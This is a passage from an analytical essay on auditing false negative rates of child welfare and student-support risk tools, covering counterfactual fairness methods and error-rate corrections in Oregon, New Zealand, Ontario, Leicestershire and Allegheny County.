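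Hansen and colleagues found no evidence in the research literature that older children are at greater risk because of their age. They think a major reason for the pattern is that Danish authorities receive more reports about older children. Babies cannot tell anyone what is happening to them, and the training data covered only children with at least one report. If the records understate need among babies and toddlers, an audit that used the same records to compare false negative rates by age would undercount the babies and toddlers the tool misses.

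Independent lawyers doubted that testing the tool on real cases was legal, and the developers paused further pilots. Danish projects of this kind have closed or changed direction because the law was unclear, according to the Danish research portal UC Viden. That may change, because the government has proposed a law that would open public casework to AI (Computerworld, *Professor*, 2026). The deputy chair of the Danish social workers' union has warned about the prospect (Computerworld, *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling*, 2026).

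### Harm that support prevented

Even if the records included every harm that occurred, they would still mislead if support worked. Under Rule 2 the agency reaches half of the children in need in each group, 200 in group A and 100 in group B. If support prevents harm for 120 of the 200 in group A and for none in group B, the records would include 280 harmed children in group A, of whom the agency missed 200. The recorded false negative rate would be 71% in group A and 50% in group B, although the true rate is 50% in both. If support always worked, the recorded rate would be 100% in both groups, however well the agency had chosen which children to support.

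In the Queensland study, caseworkers opened a case for 3,319 children, and the state did not investigate 2,628 of them again. Some of those 2,628 may have been safe because they got help, but the study counts every flagged child among them as flagged needlessly.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a school that tutors pupils at risk of failing an exam. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to make more false positives among boys, because some of the boys it flagged had a tutor and passed.

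Their solution is to define need as what would happen without intervention. Let Y⁰ = 1 if the child would come to harm if the agency did nothing. The counterfactual false negative rate is

P(D = 0 | Y⁰ = 1, group),

the share of children not flagged among those who would have come to harm without intervention. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, by Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, applies the same idea to equalised odds and gives a method for meeting it approximately.

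Nobody can observe Y⁰, the outcome without help, for a child whom the agency helped, so auditors have to estimate it from similar children whom the agency left alone. Suppose 100 hotline calls, each about a different child, look the same in the records. Staff screened out 60 of them, and 15 of these (25%) led to another report within six months. If the 40 calls they investigated carried the same risk, 10 would have led to another report without an investigation. If only 4 did after being investigated, an ordinary audit would count 19 children in need among the 100, and a counterfactual audit would count 25.

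This reasoning requires three assumptions.

- *Consistency:* the recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision the child actually received, and a decision about one family does not affect the outcome for another.
- *Positivity:* every kind of case had some chance of being left alone. If staff always investigate a certain kind of call, there are no similar children to compare.
- *Ignorability:* the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the child's risk.

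Under these assumptions, if μ₀ is the share of similar, uninvestigated children who came to harm, a group's counterfactual false negative rate is the sum of μ₀ over its unflagged children divided by the sum of μ₀ over all its children. Both papers improve on this with a "doubly robust" estimate, which replaces each child's μ₀ with

μ₀ + (1 − T)/(1 − π) × (Y − μ₀),

where T = 1 if staff investigated and π is the estimated probability that they would investigate a case with those records. For investigated children, the second term is zero. For the others, it corrects the prediction by the error it made, and gives more weight to children who resemble those whom staff usually investigate. The estimate is still sound if either the model of harm or the model of staff decisions is wrong, but not if both are.

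Ignorability is the least secure of the assumptions, and it cannot be tested with data. Coston and colleagues think it may be reasonable for hotline calls, because the records hold most of the information screeners use. But *Better Together?* suggests that the teams in its trial used information that the algorithm did not have. If screeners investigate a family because of something in the caller's account that is never entered in the database, that family is at higher risk than families with similar records, and the method underestimates its need.

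### Results from Allegheny's hotline

Coston and colleagues used more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline, with over 1,000 pieces of information about each. They compared an ordinary model, trained on every recorded outcome, with a counterfactual model trained only on calls that staff had screened out. Both predicted whether a child would be reported again within six months. The researchers could not use removal from the home as the outcome because only investigated children can be removed, which leaves no data on the risk of removal without an investigation.

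Removal can't be used to answer the counterfactual question, but the alternative, a repeat report, is the outcome the county had dropped because it reflects who gets reported. Counterfactual rates therefore account for the effect of past decisions, but not for bias in reporting.

By the doubly robust estimate, the counterfactual model was better than the ordinary model, which underestimated risk for both Black and white children. The ordinary model looked better when the two were checked against recorded outcomes. Those outcomes also made the counterfactual model look poorly calibrated by race, because staff had investigated Black families more often and the investigations had reduced later reports.

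Coston and colleagues then checked both models against social workers' later decisions to place children outside the home. Staff screened in half of all calls at the time. If they had chosen those calls using the ordinary model, they would have screened out nearly half of the cases that ended in placement, compared with 27% using the counterfactual model. Placement is itself a decision by the agency, but this check does not rely on the untestable assumption.

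Mishler and colleagues estimated the gap between Black and white children on the same data. They first removed the roughly 20% of calls that staff were almost certain to investigate, although including them changed little. For a model that flagged the riskiest quarter, the counterfactual false negative rates differed by 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 17 points, even with tens of thousands of calls.

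They also tried to bring both error rates within one point of each other. The corrected tool flagged everybody when they weighted a missed child more than twice as heavily as a needless flag, and almost nobody when they weighted a needless flag more than one and a half times as heavily as a missed child. Both rules satisfy equalised odds, but neither helps a hotline worker choose.

### Equalising the wrong rate

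An agency that equalises recorded false negative rates can create a gap in the counterfactual rates, which are measured against what would have happened without support. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases in two groups with identical risk. Support cut the risk by 90%, and staff had given it to 71% of one group and 40% of the other. The score-based counterfactual rates began at 0.50 in both groups. A standard method made the recorded rates equal at 0.63, but the counterfactual rates became 0.58 for the group that had received more support and 0.64 for the group that had received less.

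Mishler and colleagues give the example of a school where, without tutors, 40% of minority pupils and 20% of other pupils would fail. The school already gives tutors to 60% of the minority pupils and 40% of the others. A tool has the same recorded error rates in both groups, missing 20% of the pupils who fail and flagging 10% of those who pass. If tutoring always works, the tool misses 62% of the minority pupils who need a tutor and 48% of the others who need one. If the school then gave tutors only to flagged pupils, it would reach fewer of the minority pupils who need one than it did before it had the tool.

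Both results come from simulations. Coston and colleagues did not try the correction on the Allegheny data, where the recorded rates were already similar for Black and white families.

Analysts who ask a language model to build a risk score can easily repeat the mistake. For *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risk from a child welfare dataset. Without a hint about the problem, the code from the six older models never accounted for past decisions, and the code from the five newer ones did so in 23% of responses. In 57% of the newer models' responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. Adding a simple description of how decisions affect outcomes was usually enough to get suitable code from the newer models.

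### What an agency can measure

An agency can start by calculating the false negative rate with more than one outcome, including at least one its own staff do not control. *Better Together?* built an index of harm from statewide hospital records, which do not depend on anyone's memory or on a report to child protection. These records miss neglect that never leads to an admission, and families differ in how readily they seek care. But if a gap between two groups appears in removals, repeat reports and hospital admissions, biased reporting is a less likely explanation. A gap that appears only in repeat reports is a reason to look at who makes the reports.

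The agency can also publish a range for each group's false negative rate. If a group has n recorded children in need, of whom the agency missed m, and h more children in need whom it neither flagged nor recorded, the rate is (m + h)/(n + h). Under Rule 2, if h is at most 100 in each group, the range is 50% to 60% for group A and 50% to 66.7% for group B. From ranges like these, the agency cannot tell whether the rates are equal or which is higher. The maximum for h is a judgement, and readers can dispute it more easily if the agency states it.

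Evidence about h has to come from children the agency did not flag. Reviewing only the cases that ended badly is not enough, because those cases are a biased sample. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) describes a similar problem in basketball, where the league's referee reports list missed fouls only from the parts of games they cover, and only if reviewers think the fouls mattered. Reviewing a small random sample of the unflagged children avoids this bias. Where calls reach hotline staff more or less at random, an agency can also compare screeners. If some screeners pass on nearly every report, the need found in their cases shows how much their stricter colleagues miss.

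In group B, Rule 2 leaves 850 children unflagged. Suppose the agency picks 170 of them at random, has experienced staff assess them, and finds 40 in need. At that rate, about 200 of the 850 are in need, so the estimated false negative rate is 200 out of 300 children in need, or 66.7%. Allowing for sampling error, the rate is probably between 60% and 71%, a range that excludes the 50% calculated from the files.

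Staff could assess the sample from the files alone, by contacting schools and doctors, or by visiting. A visit finds the most, but it subjects families to scrutiny without any grounds in their records. File reviews are less intrusive, but they miss needs that the files don't record. Doctors face a similar problem when they withdraw treatment from a patient after a cardiac arrest, since nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements for such patients and does its evaluation separately for them and for patients whose outcome is certain. An agency could likewise report the need it has confirmed separately from the need its reviewers suspect.

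A sample of this size would require more assessments than group B has places. The agency would then also know of 40 children in need, with all 400 places already taken.

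## What happened when error rates were corrected

In 2020, analysts at Oregon's Department of Human Services knew of no other child welfare agency that had corrected a risk score to make its error rates more equal. According to *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness*, other agencies either ignored the question or measured the gaps without correcting them. Since then, researchers have tested corrections on past records from New Zealand, England and Canada. Most brought the chosen measure closer to equality, but several also raised the share of children in need who were not flagged, sometimes in the group with the most need.

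### How Oregon corrected its scores for children going home

The analysts trained Oregon's tool for children going home from foster care on records from August 2011 to January 2020, and counted a return as failed if the child was back in care for at least 14 days within a year. The tool uses the child's racial or ethnic group as an input. About 73% of the time, a child whose return failed scores higher than a child whose return lasted, which is only moderately good. The low-risk, average-risk and high-risk thresholds divide the scores into four tiers. In the top tier 51% of returns failed, compared with 7% in the bottom tier and 17% overall.

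The analysts wanted equalised odds because they cared about both kinds of error. To measure how close a threshold came to this, they took every pair of the four racial and ethnic groups in their data and divided the smaller false negative rate by the larger, then did the same with the false positive rates. The lowest of these 12 ratios is the parity measure, and a value of 1 would mean that all groups had the same error rates. At the average-risk threshold, the tool needlessly flagged 34.0% of the Black children whose returns lasted and 20.6% of the Hispanic, Pacific Islander and Asian children whose returns lasted, a ratio of 0.61.

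They then looked for group-specific thresholds that minimise

f(θ) = (1 − w) × (1 − ERB(θ)) + w × Δ(θ, Φ).

Φ is the single threshold that would otherwise apply to everybody, and θ is the set of four group-specific thresholds. ERB(θ), named after error rate balance, measures parity. Δ(θ, Φ) is the share of children whose tier changes when θ replaces Φ. The weight w, which runs from 0 to 1, sets the penalty for changing a score. Only parity counts at w = 0, and the best choice at w = 1 is to keep the single threshold.

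The penalty on changed scores is a proxy for lost accuracy. The analysts reasoned that any measure of performance can shift when children change tier, so fewer changes mean a smaller possible loss. But Δ counts a change that corrects a mistake the same as one that introduces a mistake.

The analysts tried 101 values of w on 200 random samples. Many children had gone home more than once, so each sample included a child at most once. Even the thresholds that made error rates most equal changed fewer than 5% of the scores, so the analysts chose those. The corresponding values of w were 0.17 for the low-risk threshold, 0.23 for the average-risk threshold and 0 for the high-risk threshold, so the penalty for changing scores had little influence. At the average-risk threshold, the improvement in parity lowered the first part of the formula by about 0.16, while changing 5% of the scores would add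 only about 0.01 to the second part.

### Who gained and who lost in Oregon

The correction changed 4.76% of scores. In the table, each gap is the difference in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

| Threshold | Parity measure | Accuracy | Gap in false negative rates | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.68 → 0.83 | 46% → 45% | 4.6 → 1.3 | 19.0 → 8.6 |
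| Average-risk | 0.61 → 0.82 | 71% → 70% | 6.5 → 5.9 | 13.4 → 4.2 |
| High-risk | 0.59 → 0.87 | 83% → 83% | 10.0 → 8.8 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

Parity improved a great deal at all three thresholds, and accuracy fell by at most about one point. But most of the improvement came from a narrower gap in needless flags. The gap in missed cases closed only at the low-risk threshold and hardly changed at the other two.

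The correction procedure concentrated on false positive rates largely because parity was measured as a ratio of error rates. At the high-risk threshold, the tool originally missed 66.9% of failed returns among Native American children and 76.9% among white children, a ratio of 0.87, which looks nearly equal. The false positive rates were much smaller, at 3.4% and 5.7% for the groups furthest apart, so their ratio was only 0.6. If the analysts had compared recall, the share of failed returns the tool caught, the lowest ratio at this threshold would have risen only from 0.70 to 0.72. The rise in the parity measure from 0.59 to 0.87 is therefore little reassurance to an agency mainly concerned about missed children.

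The results by group at the average-risk threshold, which was 0.1275 for everyone before the correction, are as follows.

| Group | Share of returns | Returns that failed | New threshold | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5% | 20.7% | 0.146 | 35.2% → 38.3% | 34.0% → 29.4% |
| Native American | 10% | 19.7% | 0.135 | 32.5% → 34.3% | 31.0% → 28.7% |
| White | 66% | 17.3% | 0.124 | 39.0% → 38.1% | 27.9% → 28.7% |
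| Hispanic, Pacific Islander or Asian | 19% | 14.1% | 0.110 | 38.1% → 32.4% | 20.6% → 25.2% |

The correction raised the thresholds for Black and Native American children, so the tool missed more of their failed returns. For Black children, the false negative rate rose from 11.3% to 12.9% at the low-risk threshold and from 70.6% to 75.5% at the high-risk threshold. For Native American children, it rose from 10.5% to 11.7% and from 66.9% to 68.3% at the same thresholds. The rate fell at every threshold for Hispanic, Pacific Islander and Asian children, whose returns were the least likely to fail. These changes largely cancelled out overall, and at the high-risk threshold the tool missed 75% of all failed returns both before and after the correction.

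Before the correction, the average-risk threshold missed a smaller share of failed returns among Black children than among white children. Afterwards it missed a slightly larger share. Equalising false negative rates alone would have raised the threshold for Black children less. But equalised odds also required fewer needless flags among Black children, and this method could achieve that only by raising their threshold further.

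Of every 1,000 Black children who go home, about 207 return to care within a year. At the average-risk threshold, the correction misses about six more of those 207 and needlessly flags about 36 fewer of the others. Black families as a whole therefore gain if needlessly flagging a child does more than about a sixth as much harm as missing one who will return to care. That is plausible if a flag keeps children in foster care longer, but much less so if it only brings extra services.

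Other measures of fairness got worse, as expected from the impossibility theorems. The scores became less well calibrated and their precision less equal across groups, although the original scores were not well calibrated either. In their bottom tier, returns had failed only about half as often in one group as in another. The groups' ratios of needless flags to missed cases also moved further apart, and Hellman regards such a difference as possible evidence of unfairness.

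The analysts warn that their results may be optimistic because they chose the thresholds and measured the effects on the same children. Setting aside some records for testing would have left too few children in the smaller groups. They also argue that a separate test may be unnecessary because each child's score came from a model that had not seen that child's records, and the data covered every return in the period rather than a sample. But the tool was meant for future children, and thresholds that closely fit past records may work less well for them.

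Oregon's tool was meant for children who had spent 90 days in care, only 36% of whom go home within the following year. Error rates can be calculated only for children who did go home, so the correction might not equalise them among all the children the tool would score. Oregon never found out, because it paused the pilot, citing inadequate data. In June 2022, its spokesman told the Associated Press that it did not expect to resume the pilot soon.

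### The hotline tool that Oregon dropped

Oregon's Safety at Screening Tool, which the state introduced in 2018, was a separate model for hotline calls. It was inspired by the Allegheny tool but used only child welfare records. Its "fairness correction" was an earlier version of the one described above, without the penalty on changed scores.

In May 2022, the department told staff that they would stop using the tool at the end of June. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, reported that the aim was to reduce disparities in which families the state investigates. The department's spokesman would not discuss any disparities that had influenced the decision. In Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use*, he said the state had decided in 2021 to adopt Structured Decision Making, a screening process that relies on information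 about the particular family, and could not fit a score built from aggregate data into it. He denied that biased results or press coverage had prompted the change.

Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, had questioned the department about racial bias and saw the decision as a response. He said that decisions about children and families were too important to give to "untested algorithms". A few weeks earlier, the Associated Press had published research on the Allegheny tool. The researchers estimated that, if the tool had selected a comparable share of calls, it would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of all others. Allegheny officials called this hypothetical because staff could always override the score.

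The research was on Allegheny's tool, which did not have Oregon's correction. Neither news report gives error rates by group for the Oregon tool, so its closure is not evidence that the correction failed. But Oregon stopped using both of its corrected tools without showing whether the corrections had made any difference to children.

### A larger correction in New Zealand

The gap in false negative rates between Māori and other children in New Zealand was much wider than any in Oregon. Barmomanesh (2025), in *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*, trained a model on linked government records about children reported to child protection in 2017 and early 2018. A child counted as in need if the records showed a care and protection concern within four years. To correct the gap, Barmomanesh penalised the model during training for unequal error rates and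 for flagging different shares of the two groups, rather than setting separate thresholds. The results below are for 16,233 children whose records were not used in training.

| | Māori: before | Māori: after | Other children: before | Other children: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 77.1% | 69.0% | 48.2% | 58.6% |
| False negative rate | 14.3% | 21.0% | 36.1% | 26.3% |
| False positive rate | 62.0% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 43.0% |
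| Precision | 70.8% | 72.9% | 67.7% | 64.1% |

The correction reduced the gap in false negative rates from nearly 22 percentage points to about 5, and the gap in false positive rates from 30 to 9. The model still flagged almost the same number of children overall and ranked them nearly as well as before. The main downside was that the correction shifted errors from one group to the other.

Of every 1,000 Māori children reported, the corrected model misses about 43 more who are in need and needlessly flags about 38 fewer who are not. Of every 1,000 other children reported, it misses about 50 fewer and needlessly flags about 55 more. These estimates use the shares of children in need implied by the figures, about 64% of the reported Māori children and 51% of the others. Barmomanesh considers the rise in missed Māori children modest compared with the larger fall in needless flags, but that compares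 percentages of two groups of different sizes, children in need and children not in need.

The thesis provides some evidence that the original model did not exaggerate the risk to Māori children, although Barmomanesh believes it did. If it had, the correction would be easier to defend. Among children in the lowest twentieth of scores, about 30% of Māori children had a later concern on record, compared with 25% of the others, so the original model if anything understated Māori children's recorded risk at that level. After the correction, Māori and other children with the same score differed even more in recorded risk. The recorded concerns could be biased, because Māori families may attract more attention from the authorities. In that case, some of the 43 extra missed children were not in need, but there is no way to tell from the records how many.

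The correction also affected Pacific children, whom Barmomanesh did not consider separately but counted as non-Māori. Their false negative rate fell from 33% to 23%, but their false positive rate rose from 44% to 56%, which is higher than the corrected rate for Māori children. Barmomanesh found no negative effect on Pacific children. The drop in missed cases is a gain, but a family that faces a needless investigation could reasonably dispute that finding.

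Barmomanesh ran the kind of test that Oregon lacked, applying the corrected model to 53,997 children from the 2018 cohort. The model kept nearly all of its improvement. The ratio between the groups' true positive rates was 0.75 before the correction, 0.93 in the 2017 test and 0.92 in the 2018 test. The ratio between their false positive rates was 0.51 before the correction, 0.83 in the 2017 test and 0.80 in the 2018 test. The small decline is reassuring, especially since the pandemic disrupted contact between families and the authorities during the follow-up period.

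The corrected model also appears to have identified need better than staff did. Staff took further action on 53% of the reported children and reached 62% of those in need. The model would have flagged 64% and reached 77%. Flagging more children usually reaches more of those in need, but it also tends to include a larger share who are not. Here, 69% of the children flagged by the model were in need, slightly more than the 67% among those staff acted on.

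### A correction that took struggling students off the list

McConvey and colleagues used 168,550 records of students starting at a public college in Ontario and found that one correction sharply increased the number of students whom advisers would have missed. The students are mostly adults, so the results apply to children's services only by analogy, but the advisers' list works in a similar way.

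The college could not inspect or change the commercial system it used, so the researchers built a similar model, treated it as closed and applied six published corrections to its results. They counted students as struggling if they did not finish their programme in the allowed time, including those who transferred elsewhere.

Before calibration, the model missed 37.4% of struggling domestic students and 41.3% of struggling international students. After calibration, it missed 43.8% and 56.3%. Calibration shortened the list from about 23% of students to 18% and widened the gap between the groups from about 4 percentage points to 12.5, which McConvey and colleagues describe as a slight widening. The published rates imply that about 34% of domestic students and 16% of international students struggled, so the group with less need again had the higher false negative rate.

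The next table shows the results for 42,138 students whose records the researchers had set aside. These corrections were meant to reduce differences between domestic and international students.

| Correction | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, after calibration | 43.8% | 56.3% | 0 |
| One adjusted threshold for everybody | 49.9% | 56.4% | 942 |
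| A separate model for each group | 43.8% | 56.3% | 0 |
| Relabelling borderline cases | 38.4% | 58.2% | 1,141 |
| Reversing predictions with a high "bias score" | 43.8% | 55.1% | 76 |
| Replacing predictions judged biased | 43.8% | 77.3% | 706 |
| Listing about half of each group | 16.4% | 8.7% | 15,485 |

The 77.3% comes from a method that replaces biased predictions about a disadvantaged group with favourable ones. The researchers treated the smaller group, international students, as disadvantaged, and a prediction of success as favourable. The method therefore took 706 international students off the list, nearly halving their number on it. By my calculation from the published rates, about four in five of those 706 went on to struggle.

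McConvey and colleagues say the method helped a group that was already better off, because international students were more likely to be predicted to succeed. But in a support programme, international students were worse off, because the model missed a larger share of the students in that group who needed help. The method was applied to the group with the higher false negative rate and raised that rate further, because it counted staying off the support list as the benefit.

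The researchers tried the borderline method again, treating domestic students as the disadvantaged group. It then missed 49.9% of struggling domestic students and 46.2% of struggling international students, much closer to equal than before. Judging by the published rates, overall accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. But the list became slightly shorter and left off about 230 more struggling students in total. The method can therefore widen or narrow the gap depending on which group is treated as disadvantaged, a setting that a college might never examine.

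When "equal opportunity" refers to students who succeed, correcting for gender can cause a model to miss more students who struggle. McConvey and colleagues used the bias-score method to bring the true positive rates of women and men (the share of successful students whom the model predicts will succeed) within five points of each other. It did so by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of struggling women whom the model missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the share of struggling men from 40.6% to 73.4%. The researchers call results like these "fairness theatre" because the reported measure improves while the students who need help are worse off.

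Some groups were too small for any of the methods to help reliably. The test data included only 42 students whose gender was unknown or not recorded as male or female. After calibration, the model missed an estimated 29% of struggling students in this group, but the margin of error ran from 12% to 48%. Large gaps between age groups also remained. The calibrated model missed 43% of struggling students under 25 and about 67% of those over 35, and most of the corrections for age hardly changed either figure.

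The simulations covered one college and used a substitute for the commercial model, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Some students in the records had also received support, which may have changed their results.

### When the number of flags changes

The last method in the Ontario table seems to do best, missing only 16.4% and 8.7% of struggling students, because it lists about half of all students. At that rate, McConvey and colleagues note, a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would give each adviser about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. They think a college can realistically contact between 8% and 25% of its students. Comparisons of false negative rates before and after a correction therefore need to account for how many people the agency flags.

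In *Identifying Early Help Referrals for Local Authorities with Machine Learning*, Lima Neto, Bailiss and colleagues (2023) studied early help in Leicestershire, England. They used the council's records, mostly about schooling, of 14,360 children and young people assessed between 2019 and 2022. The council had given 33% of them intensive early help, referred 57% to less intensive services such as holiday activities, and taken no action for 10%. The researchers trained a separate model to predict each decision and used the false negative rate as their measure of bias.

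The model for intensive early help caught 83% of the young people who received it, but its precision was only 38%, compared with 33% for choosing at random. The model must therefore have flagged about 72% of everyone assessed, which would hardly help a council decide whom to see first.

The model missed 19% of girls and 16% of boys, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers still tried two standard corrections. Both narrowed the differences between groups but raised the overall false negative rate. Because there was little bias to correct, the main effect was that the model missed more young people.

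The model for less intensive services had larger gaps. Its false negative rate was 38% for children under 7.5, 21% for those between 7.5 and 12.5, and 3% for older children. One correction set new thresholds and raised the false negative rate by more than 30 points in every group. This is worse than the levelling down described earlier, because every group was worse off. The other correction retrained the model with a penalty for unequal rates. It reduced the overall false negative rate from 21% to 15% and brought the groups closer together, while precision fell only from 61% to 59%.

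The corrected model flagged about 82% of the young people, up from 74%. The study does not compare it with an uncorrected model that flagged as many, so there is no way to tell how much of the apparent improvement for everybody came from the correction and how much from the extra flags.

About three-quarters of the young people who did not get less intensive services received intensive early help instead. A young child whom this model missed might therefore still have received support, because the model for intensive help might have flagged the same child. All three models predict the council's own decisions, so a false negative means that the model disagreed with council staff, not necessarily that the child had an unmet need. The study also leaves out 23,420 young people whom nobody had referred for assessment, some of whom may have needed help most.

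The Los Angeles misdemeanour programme avoided the problem of extra flags because its list had 150 places before and after the correction. Equalising recall gave more of those places to Hispanic people, whom the original list had under-represented, and reduced precision very little.

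## Missed cases after caseworkers see the score

Researchers tested the corrections in New Zealand, England and Ontario on past records, and counted a child or student as missed if the model did not flag them. In practice, agency staff see the score and then decide whom to help. If something in a call worries them, they may help a child the model missed, and they may decide not to help a child it flagged. The agency's false negative rate, and the gap in that rate between groups, can therefore differ a good deal from the model's.

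### Three rates that could be equal

Allegheny County's hotline tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, but staff get a recommendation only towards the ends of the scale. If the score is above 17 and the report involves a child aged 16 or under, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of a number, and staff must investigate unless a supervisor agrees to screen the report out. Since 2018, a low-risk notice has recommended screening out some low-scoring reports about older children, although staff can still investigate them without approval. For all other reports, staff see the number and decide for themselves. An auditor could calculate separate false negative rates for the score, the recommendation and the final decision, and the group with the higher rate might differ among the three.

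Suppose a recommendation misses a share m of the children in need in a group. Staff then turn down a share u of the children in need whom it included, and support a share v of those whom it missed. The agency's false negative rate in that group is

m × (1 − v) + (1 − m) × u.

In the worked example, suppose the agency uses Rule 2 as a recommendation, so m is 50% in both groups. Staff see the scores and give the 50 places meant for children in group B who score 0.4 to the 50 children in group A who score 0.8 but whom Rule 2 left out. In group A, they pick up 40 of the 200 children in need whom the recommendation missed, so v is 20%. In group B, they turn down 20 of the 100 children in need whom it included, so u is 20%. The agency then misses 40% of the children in need in group A and 60% in group B, exactly as under Rule 1.

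Staff can also close a gap between groups left by the model. If callers' accounts let them identify which of group B's children at 0.4 are really at high risk, the agency could miss about 47% of cases in each group while the score's false negative rates stayed at 40% and 60%.

If the aim is to treat children in need fairly, false negative rates should be equal in the final decisions rather than in the tool's predictions. Children in need have a claim to support, and a correct prediction doesn't meet that claim unless someone acts on it. In the Queensland study by Jenkins and Tilbury, the gap in false negative rates between Indigenous and other children was 20 percentage points for the tool but only 6 for the caseworkers' decisions, because caseworkers passed over far more children in both groups than the tool did.

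The other two rates are still useful. An agency can calculate the score's false negative rates before it starts using a tool, when there are no decisions to measure. Later, if the recommendations miss cases at the same rate in both groups but the decisions do not, the gap comes from how staff respond to the recommendations, and a new model will not fix it.

### The gap in investigations in Allegheny County

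*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies what staff in Allegheny County did before and after the county introduced the tool in August 2016. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that the county hired them to build the tool and that they still work with the county, which is a reason to check favourable results closely.

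The study covers 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019, mostly about neglect. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, so staff have a choice only about the rest. The researchers counted a report as Black if it involved at least one Black child, and as White if it involved a White child and no Black children. They compared the gap in investigation rates between the two groups before and after the tool was introduced.

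Before caseworkers saw the score, they investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about White children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with the same risk score and similar allegations, the gap fell by 3.1 points from 6.4, or nearly half. It fell most, by 6 points, among reports that scored 18 or more, most of which trigger the high-risk notice.

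This design assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. The researchers' finding of no consistent trend in the gap before 2016 supports that assumption. But the overall gap partly reopened in later years, and only the fall among high-scoring reports lasted. Earlier studies also found less change in racial disparities. An independent evaluation of the tool's first 17 months found no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes by race, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023). Another study, whose abstract appears on The Talking Machines, found that the tool had not changed racial disparities, although staff decisions had moved closer to the scores.

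Accounts also differ on the size of the effect. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* gives an 83% fall in the investigation gap among the highest-risk reports, while the 2026 article gives 65%.

### The gap in removals

Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at how often a court removed a child from home within three months of a report. The investigators who visit families do not see the score, so the tool can affect removals only by changing which families they visit.

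The Black-White gap fell by 1.9 points in the before-and-after comparison. Because other changes at the same time might have affected Black or White families, the researchers used abuse reports as a check. Staff investigated every abuse report both before and after 2016, so the tool could not have changed which ones they investigated. The researchers subtracted the change in the removal gap among abuse reports from the change among the other reports. This triple-difference design compares Black with White families, after with before, and reports that the tool could affect with reports that it could not.

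The gap fell by 1.7 points, or 48%. The fall is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to no change.

The abuse reports are also a weaker check than they seem, because they would barely reflect the effects of the opioid crisis. The researchers note that the crisis mainly affected White communities in this period. It could have raised removals among White families and narrowed the gap even if the tool had no effect. A caregiver's substance abuse came up in 21.5% of the reports where staff had a choice but in only 3.5% of the abuse reports. The researchers adjust for drug and alcohol concerns, which should remove part of the problem.

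### Did the county miss fewer children?

A smaller gap in investigations can be good or bad for children, depending on whom staff stopped investigating. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted how often staff screened out a report and a court then removed a child within six months. This fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports about White children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of reports about Black children.

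In every 10,000 reports, staff missed 33 fewer White cases and 32 fewer Black cases. The gap between the groups stayed at 1.5 percentage points, but the ratio rose from 2.0 to 2.3 because a nearly equal drop is proportionally larger for the group with the lower rate. An agency that tracked only the ratio would conclude that things had got worse. This is progress if judged by the worst-off group's rate or by the number of children missed, and it is the reverse of levelling down.

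The evidence for a fall in missed cases is weaker for Black children. The published tests are one-sided and can detect only a fall. The p-value for reports about Black children is 0.047, and testing for a change in either direction would roughly double it. There is also no comparison group, because staff never screen out abuse reports.

These figures are also shares of all reports, not of the children in need, so they are not false negative rates. The same table's rows for abuse reports show this. Staff investigated every abuse report, so the false positive rate for those reports must be 100%, but the table gives 94.2% for White reports and 89.3% for Black reports before the tool. These percentages are lower because the denominator is all abuse reports, including those in which a court removed a child.

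The article's other figures allow a rough estimate of the real false negative rates. The average investigation rate, the gap between the groups and the change in each are enough to calculate how often staff investigated each group. Subtracting the investigations that led to no removal leaves those that did. In the table, the first two rows are published figures and the others are estimates.

| Share of reports | White: before | White: after | Black: before | Black: after |
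|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then a removal within six months | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, no removal within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, all | 39.8% | 39.2% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| Investigated, then a removal within six months | 2.8% | 3.6% | 7.9% | 5.5% |
| **False negative rate** | **35%** | **25%** | **28%** | **33%** |

On these estimates, the county used to miss a larger share of the White cases that ended in removal, and now misses a larger share of the Black ones, by about the same margin. Small errors could change the estimates a lot, because the fourth row is a small difference between two large numbers. If the White investigation rate before the tool were off by up to one percentage point, the 35% could be anywhere from 28% to 46%. But the fall in the share of White cases missed fits the independent evaluation, which found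 that accuracy had improved mainly for White children.

The false negative rate for Black children rose even though staff missed fewer Black cases, because removals after an investigation fell faster. If the county had been removing some Black children who did not need it, the earlier rate of 28% was too low and part of the rise is not real. But if staff now screen out some Black children whom an investigator would have found in danger, and nobody reports them again, the true rate has risen by more than the table suggests. We can't tell from the county's records which reading is right, because removal is only a proxy for need.

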